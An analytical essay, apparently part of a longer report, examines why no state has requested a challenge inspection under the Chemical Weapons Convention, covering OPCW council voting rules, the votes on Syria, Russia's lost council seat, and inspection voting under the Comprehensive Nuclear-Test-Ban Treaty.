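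A challenge inspection in Russia would add little. The Convention allows a state to keep riot control agents for policing but forbids their use as a method of warfare, so finding tear gas in a Russian depot would not by itself show a violation. The evidence of a violation is at the front, in spent grenades, soil and injured soldiers, and Ukraine can collect much of it without Russia's permission.

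Other governments have left the first investigation of alleged chemical weapons use in Sudan to the Sudanese government, the party accused. In November 2026, Britain cited reports suggesting more systematic use and again called on Sudan to finish its national investigation and share the findings. Britain presented the reports as allegations, and no public finding has confirmed or refuted them. Leaving the inquiry to Sudan's government gives it control of the evidence and the timetable.

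### Testing the explanations

Governments seldom explain why they did not do something, so the usual accounts of why no state has requested a challenge inspection are guesses about motive, though some fit the cases much better than others.

Fear of exposing intelligence is a good explanation for the lack of a request about Iran, since the whole council would have seen the information behind it. It hardly explains the lack of one about Barzah, because the allies revealed which site they suspected when they fired missiles at it. Greengarden adds that Syrians had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks, so an accuser could rely on public evidence. But videos of attacks don't show where the army keeps its weapons, so an accuser may still need a secret source to choose a site.

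The accused might also demand an inspection in return. Greengarden would reduce this risk by having several states make the request together, and he expects the council to block a baseless counter-request. That expectation is doubtful, because the voting rule makes a Syrian request as hard to block as an American one. Russia's behaviour in 2021 shows that an accused state could well retaliate, at least with questions. Five governments still questioned Russia again in 2026, although facing questions in return would be far less of a burden than an inspection of one of their own military sites.

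A report that found nothing could help a violator, as Asada warned. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, similarly worried that if inspectors investigating attacks in Syria found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the OPCW. The Barzah case partly supports this fear, since critics of the 2018 strikes could point to the previous year's clean inspections. The Convention sets no limit on the number of requests, so a clean report would not legally prevent a second one, but the accuser would probably find it harder to justify.

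It is less clear how much a powerful ally protects the accused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of requests to great-power patrons, and Russia was Syria's patron. But to block an inspection, a patron on the council would need thirty other members to vote with it. It can do much more after the inspectors report, when a minority of the council or a Security Council veto can prevent a response. A government that expects this outcome may see little point in requesting an inspection.

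Doubts about access have a firmer basis. Syria delayed the first Barzah inspection, and Russia rejected the terms of a visit it had requested. The discoveries in Syria came after a change of government, with the new government's cooperation. But a refusal would still help the accuser, because it would be a visible breach of the treaty and the accuser would no longer have to prove that the weapons existed. This explanation therefore depends partly on the same pessimism about what the council would do next.

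Some obstacles are practical. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated the airports or other points of entry that inspectors would use, and only 51 had given permanent clearance numbers for unscheduled aircraft. The Secretariat warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the OPCW was also missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The shortfall is too recent to explain decades without a request, but it makes a first inspection harder to carry out.

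The evidence most directly supports the explanation that states had easier alternatives. The Secretariat says that members have requested other missions in response to concerns about compliance. For Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine, these alternatives suited the evidence better than a search of an unknown site in Russia would have. This explanation fails for Iran, where the United States made an accusation but did not pursue it further. Protecting intelligence seems the best explanation in that case, although it rests on Tucker's inference, not on an admission by the US government.

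### The American power to refuse

The United States may also have had reason to be cautious about setting a precedent, because its Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests.

United States law lets the President refuse an inspection, but the Convention has no such exception and relies on managed access to protect military secrets. Under general treaty law, a government cannot cite its own legislation to excuse a breach, so a President who refused a challenge inspection that the council had not stopped would put the United States in violation. Because the law does not require a refusal, the country could keep it and still meet its obligations by never using the power.

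No challenge inspection has tested the clause that reserves the United States' right to refuse access at home. But any government that Washington accused could reply that the United States was demanding access it might itself refuse. There is no evidence that this deterred an American request, and it cannot explain why the other members made none.

### Whether an unused right still deters

Asada argues that challenge inspections can deter violations without ever being requested, as long as a would-be violator thinks a request is possible. On this view, the long absence of requests could be a sign of success. The OPCW's other work partly supports a mild version of this view. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, finds that clarification, technical help and council deadlines dealt well with members' shortcomings until chemical weapons were used in Syria.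 Many problems therefore never called for a challenge inspection. Trapp, a chemist who spent 13 years at the Secretariat, thinks that Syria and Salisbury then polarised the organisation's governing bodies.

Tucker warned in 2002 that each year without a request would make the first one more politically charged and raise the burden of proof on the accuser, until the procedure lost all credibility. Greengarden agrees that members must show they are willing to use it. The Secretariat has kept training for challenge inspections, with a workshop for 16 people in December 2024 and a live-agent exercise in May 2025. Training keeps the inspectors ready, but to deter violations, potential violators must also believe that some government will request an inspection.

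The undeclared munitions in Syria show that the threat of inspection did not deter Assad from keeping some weapons, but not whether it made him keep fewer or restrained anyone else. The absence of requests doesn't show whether the threat deters violations either, since it would be expected either way.

Records from inside a suspected programme would be better evidence. If Syrian officials dispersed weapons or gave up production because they feared a short-notice inspection, they might have recorded this in their files or might say so in testimony, and a government that cooperates with the OPCW could make both available. If the officials wrote about air strikes and routine visits but never about challenge inspections, that would support Tucker's view. A real request would test his prediction about the burden of proof, because council members would have to show how much evidence they wanted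 before allowing the inspection.

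## Syria: bloc voting at the chemical weapons organisation and the Security Council

The OPCW's council has never been asked to vote on a challenge inspection, but it has voted several times on Syria. On 11 November 2016 it ordered extra inspections there by 28 votes to four, with nine abstentions. The motion needed 28 votes, so any one supporter could have defeated it by staying away.

These inspections could go ahead only if enough members voted for them. They are the closest the OPCW has come to using a green-light rule.

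### Two thirds of every seat

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a two-thirds majority of all the council's members on matters of substance. A motion therefore needs 28 of the 41 votes, and 14 members can block it by voting against it or abstaining. Procedural questions need a simple majority of all members, which is 21. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, the council must treat it as substantive unless 28 members decide otherwise, so a simple majority can't lower the threshold by calling its motion procedural.

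The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) bar the Council from reconsidering a failed motion for four months unless 28 of its members agree. A member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference, where all OPCW members sit, makes an exception. Its seat still counts towards the Council's 41, so its debt makes it harder for the other members to reach 28. The United States, whose unpaid dues account for much of the OPCW's current shortfall, would lose its vote if its debt grew that large.

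The Convention requires the Conference to seek consensus before it votes. It places no such requirement on the council, but the council came to work by consensus too. This habit fits the treaty's origins. In *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead*, van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi (2017) credit the Convention's ambition to an exceptional spirit of cooperation as the Cold War ended.

Consensus gave a few states an informal veto that the treaty does not provide. If the Executive Council adopts only drafts that nobody opposes, a government with one of its 41 votes can hold out until the others delete the sentence it dislikes or give up. This works only while the other members prefer no decision to a contested one, and by late 2016 most of them no longer did on Syria.

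### November 2016: no vote to spare

In August 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In their reports of August and October 2016, the investigators found that the Syrian armed forces had been involved in three attacks, one in 2014 and two in 2015. They attributed a fourth attack, with sulfur mustard, to Islamic State.

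The OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2016) records the bargaining that followed. The United States submitted a draft decision on 5 October, and Russia submitted a rival one the next day. On 14 October the United States asked the council to suspend the session. The procedural motion passed with 23 votes in favour (two more than it needed), three against and 13 abstentions. The suspension gave the negotiators four weeks. Spain offered a third draft on 3 November, and six days later the United States asked to withdraw its own draft.

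Members could not reach unanimity, mainly because of Russian objections, according to an AFP account in The New Arab's *Watchdog slams Syrian regime, IS for toxic arms use*. They decided to vote once it was clear that "an overwhelming majority" supported the text. The majority was overwhelming only when abstentions are excluded, with 28 votes in favour and four against, from Russia, China, Iran and Sudan. Nine members abstained, which brought the number of withheld votes to 13, one short of a blocking minority. If Panama, Senegal or Viet Nam had abstained instead of voting in favour, the motion would have failed.

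Russia's ambassador explained his vote in the *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2016), saying that Russia did not accept the investigation's conclusions and so would not join the council in expressing concern about them.

The OPCW council's decision required the Secretariat to inspect, "as soon as security conditions permit", the sites that the joint investigation had linked to the attacks (OPCW, 2016). It also required inspections twice a year at both Barzah and Jamrayah, another site of the same Syrian research agency. The Secretariat would choose the dates.

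These inspections were to continue until the council decided to end them, which reversed the effect of the two-thirds rule. Syria's friends could have prevented the inspections by withholding 14 votes, but once the decision passed they needed 28 votes to stop them. The council also declared that its decision set no precedent, which may have helped to win over the last few supporters.

The decision set no security condition for the visits to Barzah, but Syria's security objections still delayed the first visit until almost five months after the first American draft. On paper, a challenge inspection takes about a week to get inspectors to a site.

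### April 2017: two votes in eight days

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack hit the town of Khan Sheikhoun. Eight days later the Security Council voted on a draft resolution about the attack. Under the UN Charter, a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. According to the United Nations record, ten members voted for the draft, Russia and Bolivia voted against it, and three abstained. The draft failed because Russia, a permanent member, vetoed it.

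Russia argued that the resolution was unnecessary because the OPCW was already investigating, and unacceptable because it blamed the Syrian government in advance, according to the Warsaw think tank OSW (2017). The next day, however, Russia and Iran asked the OPCW council for a new investigation. Their proposal included a visit to Shayrat, the airbase from which the United States said the attack had come, and called on member states to provide national experts. That would have let Russia place its own experts alongside the OPCW's, according to The Jordan Times' *Watchdog rejects Russian bid for new Syria attack probe*. Belgium's representative replied that the existing Fact-Finding Mission deserved full confidence and that no new structure was needed.

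The council rejected the proposal on 20 April by 21 votes to six, with 13 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the Fifty-Fourth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2017) names the states on each side, so one can compare them with the vote of five months earlier:

| Position in November 2016 | Position in April 2017 |
|---|---|
| 28 for the extra inspections | 21 against the Russian–Iranian proposal, six abstaining, one (Libya) not recorded |
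| Four against | All four for the proposal |
| Nine abstaining | Two for the proposal, seven abstaining |

Even if Libya and all 13 abstainers had voted for Russia's proposal, it would have had only 20 of the 28 votes it needed. But the Western side had lost support since 2016. Argentina, Brazil, Cameroon, Morocco, Senegal and Viet Nam had supported the inspections that year and now abstained. If they had also abstained on a new Western motion, it would have failed.

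In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Russia's ambassador blamed the Western group for the proposal's defeat but saw the many abstentions as a sign that the group's view no longer enjoyed automatic support (Shulgin, 2017). He was right about that, though the abstentions are not evidence of support for his own view. He also objected that the Fact-Finding Mission was working without visiting the site, and asked where, when and how it had obtained its samples. This was a reasonable question. The rejected proposal would have called for a visit, but it would also have put experts chosen by governments, including Syria's main ally, into an investigation of Syria.

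A year later, after the attack on Douma, Russia and Iran tried again with a short text supporting the mission that the OPCW had already decided to send. This time the council declined to vote, according to the Russian state news agency TASS's *OPCW refuses to vote Russian-Iranian draft resolution on Syria* (2018). Shulgin said that Russia had hoped for consensus, the council's earlier practice, but by then neither Russia nor any other member could rely on it.

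### How the joint investigation ended

The joint UN–OPCW investigation's mandate would expire unless the Security Council renewed it, so any permanent member could end the investigation by vetoing a renewal.

Russia vetoed a renewal of the investigative mechanism in Syria on 24 October 2017. On 16 November the Security Council considered two more drafts, one American and one Russian. According to an account reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017), Russia wanted the council to take the American draft first, lost a procedural vote on the order, and withdrew its own text. After the American draft failed, Bolivia reintroduced the Russian one, which also failed. The American draft would have encouraged the investigators to tell the council whenever they could not reach a relevant site.

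The investigation ended although both sides had proposed ways of continuing it. The inspections at Barzah and Jamrayah had no expiry date, so they did not need renewal. Whether each decision expired by default affected the outcomes as much as the difference between a veto and a two-thirds vote. If the Barzah decision had expired after a year, the same 14 withheld votes could have ended the inspections by blocking renewal.

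With the joint investigation gone, the OPCW could establish whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible.

### From the council to the Conference

Western governments then took the question of responsibility to the OPCW's Conference, where every member has a vote. A third of the members, 65 of today's 193, can force a special session within 30 days. If the session can't reach consensus, the chairman delays the vote for 24 hours. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, the 24 hours start when a member asks for a vote. The Conference then decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

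Abstentions therefore don't help to defeat a motion, whereas in the council they do. To block one, opponents need more than half as many votes as supporters, and no government has a veto.

In June 2018 the Conference voted to let the OPCW name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team to do so. The team's first report, issued in April 2020, concluded that Syrian jets had dropped sarin bombs on the village of Lataminah in March 2017 and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine barrel bomb there, according to TRT World. Syria and Russia rejected the findings.

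The vote changed what the OPCW could say but did not give its staff access to more places. Syria did not cooperate with the team or let it in, according to HSToday, an American homeland security publication. The investigators could still reach conclusions because they did not depend on the accused government's help, but their work did not remove any undeclared stocks.

In July 2020 France brought the findings back to the council, which adopted its proposal by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against it. The proposal had one vote more than it needed, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Lataminah, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. It also required inspections twice a year at the Hama and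 Shayrat airbases. Russia had wanted investigators to visit Shayrat in 2017, but the council ordered these inspections after a finding against Syria.

The council also recommended that the Conference act if Syria missed the deadline. On 12 April 2021 the identification team published a second report, which attributed a chlorine attack on Saraqib in 2018 to a Syrian helicopter. Eight days later, 46 members proposed suspending Syria's right to vote and hold office. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that negotiations on a consensus text failed. On 21 April the Conference adopted the suspension by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*.

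The result depended on what the two thirds referred to:

| Two thirds of | Votes needed | Result with 87 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against (the Conference's rule) | 68 of 102 | Passes |
| States taking part, including abstainers | 91 of 136 | Fails by 4 |
| All members (the council's method) | 129 of 193 | Fails by 42 |

Opponents would have needed 44 votes to defeat the motion under the Conference's rule. The 34 abstainers could have made up the shortfall, but 29 of them would have had to openly support Syria instead of abstaining.

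Al-Monitor (2021) called the suspension an unprecedented rebuke, but its practical effect was small. Syria had attended the council only as an observer in 2016 and 2017, and losing its vote in the Conference did not open any building to inspectors. The Conference could not expel Syria, since Article VIII forbids depriving a state of its membership. Expulsion would have been a poor idea anyway, because a state outside the Convention has no duty to admit inspectors. The stronger step was to refer the case to the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any sanctions.

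### What the inspectors had missed

When Syria joined the Convention in 2013, Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. AP (2026) reported that the OPCW now says it has reason to believe there were another 100 sites. By May 2026 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. The dozens of bombs and rockets found that spring were at undeclared sites.

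i24NEWS reported in *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that a Syrian official had told Reuters the new authorities had found raw materials and munitions like those used in earlier gas attacks. In July 2026 the council approved a plan to destroy part of the stockpile at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, including materials for making a nerve agent.

These finds support the suspicion behind the council's decisions of 2016 and 2020, but they also suggest that the decisions achieved little. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the council itself referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former regime. The council could name four sites and order inspectors to visit them, but the weapons could be at any of a hundred others, and the government that controlled the roads did not want the inspectors to find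 them.

It's hard to say how much a challenge inspection would have added. It would not have needed 28 votes and could have gone to an undeclared site. But the accusing state would have had to pick the right site, and one team can't search a hundred places at short notice. The 100 sites are also still only suspected, and nobody will know how many held weapons until inspectors visit them.

The council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Qatar submitted the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). Syria's foreign minister called the consensus unprecedented (Sio, 2026, *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

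Inspectors had been visiting sites, taking samples, interviewing witnesses and collecting documents since February 2025, while Syria was still suspended, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*. The change of government brought this access within months, after years of votes had failed to, and the OPCW's Executive Council then rewarded it. Russia could not have withheld its consent because it no longer had a seat on that council.

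### The contest over Russia's seat

The Convention divides the council's seats among regional groups. Western Europe and other states, a group that includes the United States, have ten seats, Africa and Asia have nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean have seven, and Eastern Europe has five. One more seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Each region's states designate candidates, and the Conference elects them for two-year terms.

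In 2023 Russia received 65 votes, one short of the minimum, and lost its seat on the OPCW Executive Council to a slate of Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine. It failed to regain a seat in 2024 and again in 2025, when it received 51 votes. On 24 November 2026 it failed for the fourth time, receiving 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, TASS reported. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry argued that a state that systematically violates the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot oversee it, according to UNN's *Russia failed to secure a seat on the OPCW Executive Council*.

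Russia can still attend the OPCW council as an observer, as it did in March 2026. It can speak if the council agrees, but it can't vote.

Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained of an "unfair voting formula" that forced Russia and its supporters to vote for their direct rivals, TASS reported. The totals fit this account. The three candidates received 274 votes for two seats, which would be 137 ballots with two names on each. If so, 46 ballots named Russia and one rival, and the other 91 named both Poland and Estonia. Even without the votes that Russia's supporters had to give its rivals, Poland and Estonia would each have had 91 votes to Russia's 46, so the formula did not cost Russia the seat.

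Tarabrin also accused the winners of changing the method laid down in the Convention. He may have a better case here, because Article VIII says that one of the five East European seats should "as a rule" go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry, and Russia has an obvious claim to be that state. But "as a rule" allows exceptions, and the Convention gives the Conference the power to elect the council.

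His broadest complaint was that countries with the same military and political interests would hold more than a third of the seats. In November 2025 Slovenia, Slovakia and Ukraine had won the other three East European seats for 2026–2028, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. Once Poland and Estonia join them, the East European and Western groups will together hold 15 of the 41 seats (37%), none of them Russia's.

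The figure of 15 seats slightly overstates the number held by formal allies. Ukraine is not in NATO, and in 2016 the Western group's ten members included Australia and Switzerland, which are also outside it. NATO members would hold 14 seats only if they took all ten Western ones. But 15 is probably about right as a forecast of how governments will vote on Russia or Syria, and Japan and South Korea have often voted the same way.

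Fifteen seats give a united bloc a good deal of power to prevent decisions and very little to make them:

| Council decision | Votes needed | Withheld votes that defeat it | What 15 seats can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 21 | 21 | Neither pass it nor block it |
| Substance | 28 | 14 | Block it |
| Stopping a challenge inspection | 31 | 11 | Save the inspection |

The bloc could therefore stop the council from condemning a bloc member or ending the inspections that the council ordered in Syria. If a bloc member requested a challenge inspection, the others could make sure that it went ahead. But to pass anything of substance, the bloc would need 13 more votes from the 26 African, Asian, Latin American and Caribbean seats. In November 2016, when Russia voted against and Armenia abstained, it needed 15 votes from those seats and got exactly that many. It now needs two fewer because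 it has won all five East European seats. Two votes matter in a council that has decided these questions by margins of zero and one, but the bloc is still far from controlling it.

The balance would shift further if this happened in other regions. Russia's deputy representative claimed that members were already talking openly about blocking candidates from other regional groups, according to TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections*. No independent account confirms this. But the danger is real, since a majority that could choose among every region's nominees might in time elect a council with 28 reliable votes.

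Russia's absence from the council matters less for challenge inspections than Russia has suggested in its complaints. Any member of the Convention can request one, even without a seat on the council. The 15 could stop a Russian request only if 16 other council members voted with them. In April 2017, when Russia was badly outvoted, 19 members still declined to vote against it.

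## The nuclear test ban: thirty votes needed before inspectors may go

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would put every inspection to the kind of vote that the OPCW's council held on Syria in 2016. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and a member that suspects one may ask for an inspection. Inspectors can go only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council vote to send them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, finished four years earlier, inspectors go unless the council stops them.

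The treaty is not in force, so no council has voted under the thirty-vote rule. But accusations against Russia in 1997 and China in 2026 give some idea of how the rule would work.

### From a seismic signal to a request

The test ban relies on sensors instead of routine inspections, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, makes a sound and often leaks radioactive gas, all of which instruments can detect from far away. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the negotiations, describes the treaty's sensor network, the International Monitoring System. It has 170 seismic stations, 11 hydroacoustic stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations that detect low-frequency sound waves in the air, and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. Forty of these 80 also test for gases such as xenon, which can escape from underground tests. The designers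 aimed to detect explosions of one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and expected uncertainty about the network's true limits to deter smaller ones.

A data centre in Vienna screens out events that look natural, but the member states make the final judgement about any event. During the talks, the United States wanted the centre to do little more than list events and pass on the data. Most other delegations objected that only a few countries could analyse the data themselves, and the United States accepted a compromise in May 1996. Council members who can't interpret the signals have to rely on someone else's account of them when they vote on inspections.

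A request may use data from the monitoring system, the accuser's national technical means, or both. The treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the test-ban organisation in Vienna, requires the accuser to give the event's estimated time, location and depth with margins of error, a map of the area to inspect, and all the data behind the request. An accuser that has not first asked the other state for an explanation must say why.

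The Director-General passes the request to the accused state within six hours and to every member within 24. The accused state has 72 hours to answer the Director-General's questions. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, compared with 12 hours for the chemical weapons council.

The inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request and start work within another 72 hours, so nine days can pass before they take a measurement. The accused state knows the coordinates for almost all of that time. This matters less than it would at a chemical weapons store, because the state cannot move an underground cavity. But some evidence fades or is easy to hide. An expert group at the talks listed aftershocks, xenon gas, and traces of human activity such as roads and mining waste. China's experts said that one important form of xenon would disappear after two weeks,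 which would leave an accuser only a few days to decide whether to file.

### Where thirty votes could come from

Twenty-two withheld votes defeat a request (51 − 30 + 1 = 22). The accuser and the accused may both join the debate but not vote, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). If they have seats on the council, fewer other members are needed to block:

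| Parties with a seat on the council | Members able to vote | Votes needed to approve | Withheld votes that defeat the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51 | 30 | 22 |
| One | 50 | 30 | 21 |
| Both | 49 | 30 | 20 |

When a party to the dispute sits on the council but does not vote, this helps the inspection under the chemical weapons treaty but counts against it under the test ban, which requires thirty votes in favour. The inspection loses a certain vote if the accuser does not vote, but the accused's not voting makes no difference because it would never have voted in favour.

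In a dispute between nuclear powers, both would probably have seats on the council. Each region fills at least a third of its seats with states chosen for their nuclear capabilities and for criteria such as the number of monitoring stations they host. The five recognised nuclear powers had wanted permanent seats, as had India, Israel and Pakistan. Johnson explains that the formula assured states likely to be accused that they would always be on the council, without using the word "permanent".

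The next table covers the case where the accuser has a seat, everyone else in its region supports it, and the accused comes from another region.

| Region | Seats | Votes from the accuser's own region | Votes it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 9 | 21 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | 9 | 21 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 8 | 22 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | 7 | 23 |
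| Eastern Europe | 7 | 6 | 24 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | 6 | 24 |

Suppose the United States accuses China. It might get nine votes from its own region, six from Eastern Europe, with Russia opposed, and three from Australia, Japan and South Korea, for a total of 18. The other 12 votes it needs would have to come from the remaining 30 voters, in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and the rest of Asia and the Pacific.

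The OPCW's votes on Syria offer a rough comparison. The November 2016 majority of 28 out of 41 would scale to about 35 votes on a 51-seat council, enough to send inspectors. The 21 members that opposed Russia's proposal five months later would scale to about 26, four short. This scaling is crude, since the regions differ and the parties can't vote, but it suggests that the same governments could pass or fail a request depending on how many abstained.

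### The rule changes once the inspection starts

The council gets several more decisions after approval, and the default is not the same in each.

| Decision | Votes needed | If the council does not reach that number |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 to approve | No inspection |
| Continue after the progress report | 26 to stop | The inspection continues |
| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 to approve | No drilling |
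| Extend beyond 60 days | 26 to approve | The inspection ends |
| End early, on the inspectors' own advice | 34 to refuse | The inspection ends |

The inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the council then has 72 hours to stop the inspection. At that stage, 26 members must vote to end it, whereas 22 could have blocked the approval by not attending the vote.

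In the first phase, inspectors can fly over the area, photograph it, measure radioactivity, take samples and listen for aftershocks. If the inspection continues, they can also use more intrusive methods, such as ground-penetrating radar and seismic waves sent into the rock to look for cavities and rubble. Drilling requires a separate vote, which may be the more serious obstacle. A cavity suggests an explosion, but radioactive samples from inside it would show that the explosion was nuclear. If the radioactive gas has already dispersed, an accuser may need to win two votes, one for the inspection and one for drilling, to prove that a nuclear test took place.

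The inspection area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres or 50 kilometres in any direction. An inspection can last 60 days, or 130 with the full extension, compared with 84 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The team may have up to 40 members in the country, not counting extra staff for drilling. No state has to accept two inspections at once. Managed access applies here too.

If the council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it must consider penalizing the accusing state. It can make that state pay for the preparations, and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The treaty sets no special threshold for penalties, so they need the ordinary two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. A request can easily fail without the council having enough votes to punish the accuser. The council also needs 34 votes to act on the inspectors'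 findings, so 18 members can block action by withholding their votes.

### How the negotiators arrived at thirty

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the test ban treaty between 1994 and 1996, and many of the diplomats had just finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Johnson, who reported on the talks for a group of British organisations, writes that some tried to build on the convention's inspection rules while others tried to renegotiate them.

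The United States wanted simple decisions and quick access. Britain and France also wanted inspectors to arrive while the evidence was fresh, but they were more willing to compromise on the vote. China, India, Israel and Pakistan saw inspections as a last resort. Israel worried that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona, and asked for ten days of compulsory consultation before any request reached the council.

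Most of the governments that wanted a green light also wanted a high threshold. On a council of 51, the proposals compare like this:

| Green-light proposal | Votes needed | Withheld votes that defeat a request |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (the chairman's drafts) | 26 | 26 |
| The final treaty | 30 | 22 |
| Two thirds (China's first position, Russia, Israel) | 34 | 18 |
| Three quarters (an option for India and Pakistan) | 39 | 13 |

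Iran made the clearest red-light proposal. Its draft treaty of February 1996 would have let the first phase of an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the council voted to stop it. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that the draft gave the council 65 members, so stopping an inspection would have taken 49 votes.

Iran favored easy inspections, but its draft required requests to be based only on the international monitoring data. A government that fears accusations built on American intelligence can protect itself by restricting the evidence or by making the vote harder to win, and Iran chose to restrict the evidence.

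China wanted to exclude national technical means as evidence for an inspection request. It argued that they were selective and open to abuse, and Pakistan agreed. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called their exclusion a treaty-breaker. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks in 1996, allowed them on condition that states collected the information in line with international law, which negotiators understood to rule out espionage.

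Ramaker's draft of 28 May would have let an inspection go ahead if a simple majority of the council approved it. The Americans said they could accept this, but China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, refused. He argued that the draft reserved simple majorities for procedural questions, and that sending inspectors into a country was a question of substance. When Ramaker kept the simple majority in his text of 28 June, Sha said that China would be unable to sign.

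He then negotiated directly with the Americans and lowered his demand from two thirds to three fifths, after checking that Britain, France and Russia would accept it. Ledogar acknowledged China's fear that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the council, though he did not think the fear was justified. India was already walking away from the treaty, and the United States did not want China to follow. The two sides settled on "at least 30 affirmative votes", the only substantive change to the June text.

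Three fifths of 51 is 30.6, so a strict three-fifths rule would have required 31 votes. Thirty is halfway between the 26 that the United States wanted and the 34 that China had started from, so it looks more like a compromise than a judgment about how much support an inspection should have.

### Novaya Zemlya, August 1997

The first test of the monitoring arrangements came less than a year after the treaty opened for signature. On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American officials had noticed activity at the site and suspected a nuclear test, but Russia denied conducting one.

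Seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. They also found a smaller event that occurred at about the same place some four hours later and looked like an aftershock. In November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had concluded the event was not nuclear.

Washington could not have requested an inspection, because the treaty was not in force. Even if it had been, the limits on the inspection area would have been a problem before any vote. Inspectors must search the place where the event occurred, within an area no more than 50 kilometres across. An area that size around a point in the Kara Sea would have covered the seabed but could not have reached the test site on land, where the activity that worried the Americans took place.

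The case is a good argument for some kind of filter. A request in the first few days would have rested on a mistake, and a sceptical council could have turned it down. But the council might not have recognised the mistake in the four days it has to decide, since the US government took more than two months to drop its suspicion in public.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating the test ban. DiNanno said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. China called the charge "completely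 groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, first said that the monitoring system had detected nothing on that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed this, according to the Californian broadcaster KION. In a statement on 17 February, he added that the system had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The system can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these signals were far below that level, so the data alone could not show what had caused them (CTBTO, 2026).

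Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, was much more confident. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found a weak signal. The signal's mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

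Decoupling makes it harder to estimate an explosion's size from a weak signal. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies that found a cavity in salt had once reduced the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 70. In hard rock, where China has tested, the report expected a factor of 20 to 40, so a 500-tonne explosion would look like one of roughly 12 to 25 tonnes. Other experts think the network could detect explosions as small as a few tonnes at a known test site, where analysts can compare new signals with those of past tests. On these figures, a hidden test of several hundred tonnes is possible, but it would have risked detection.

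China also runs the monitoring stations on its territory, as every host state does. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that the US State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

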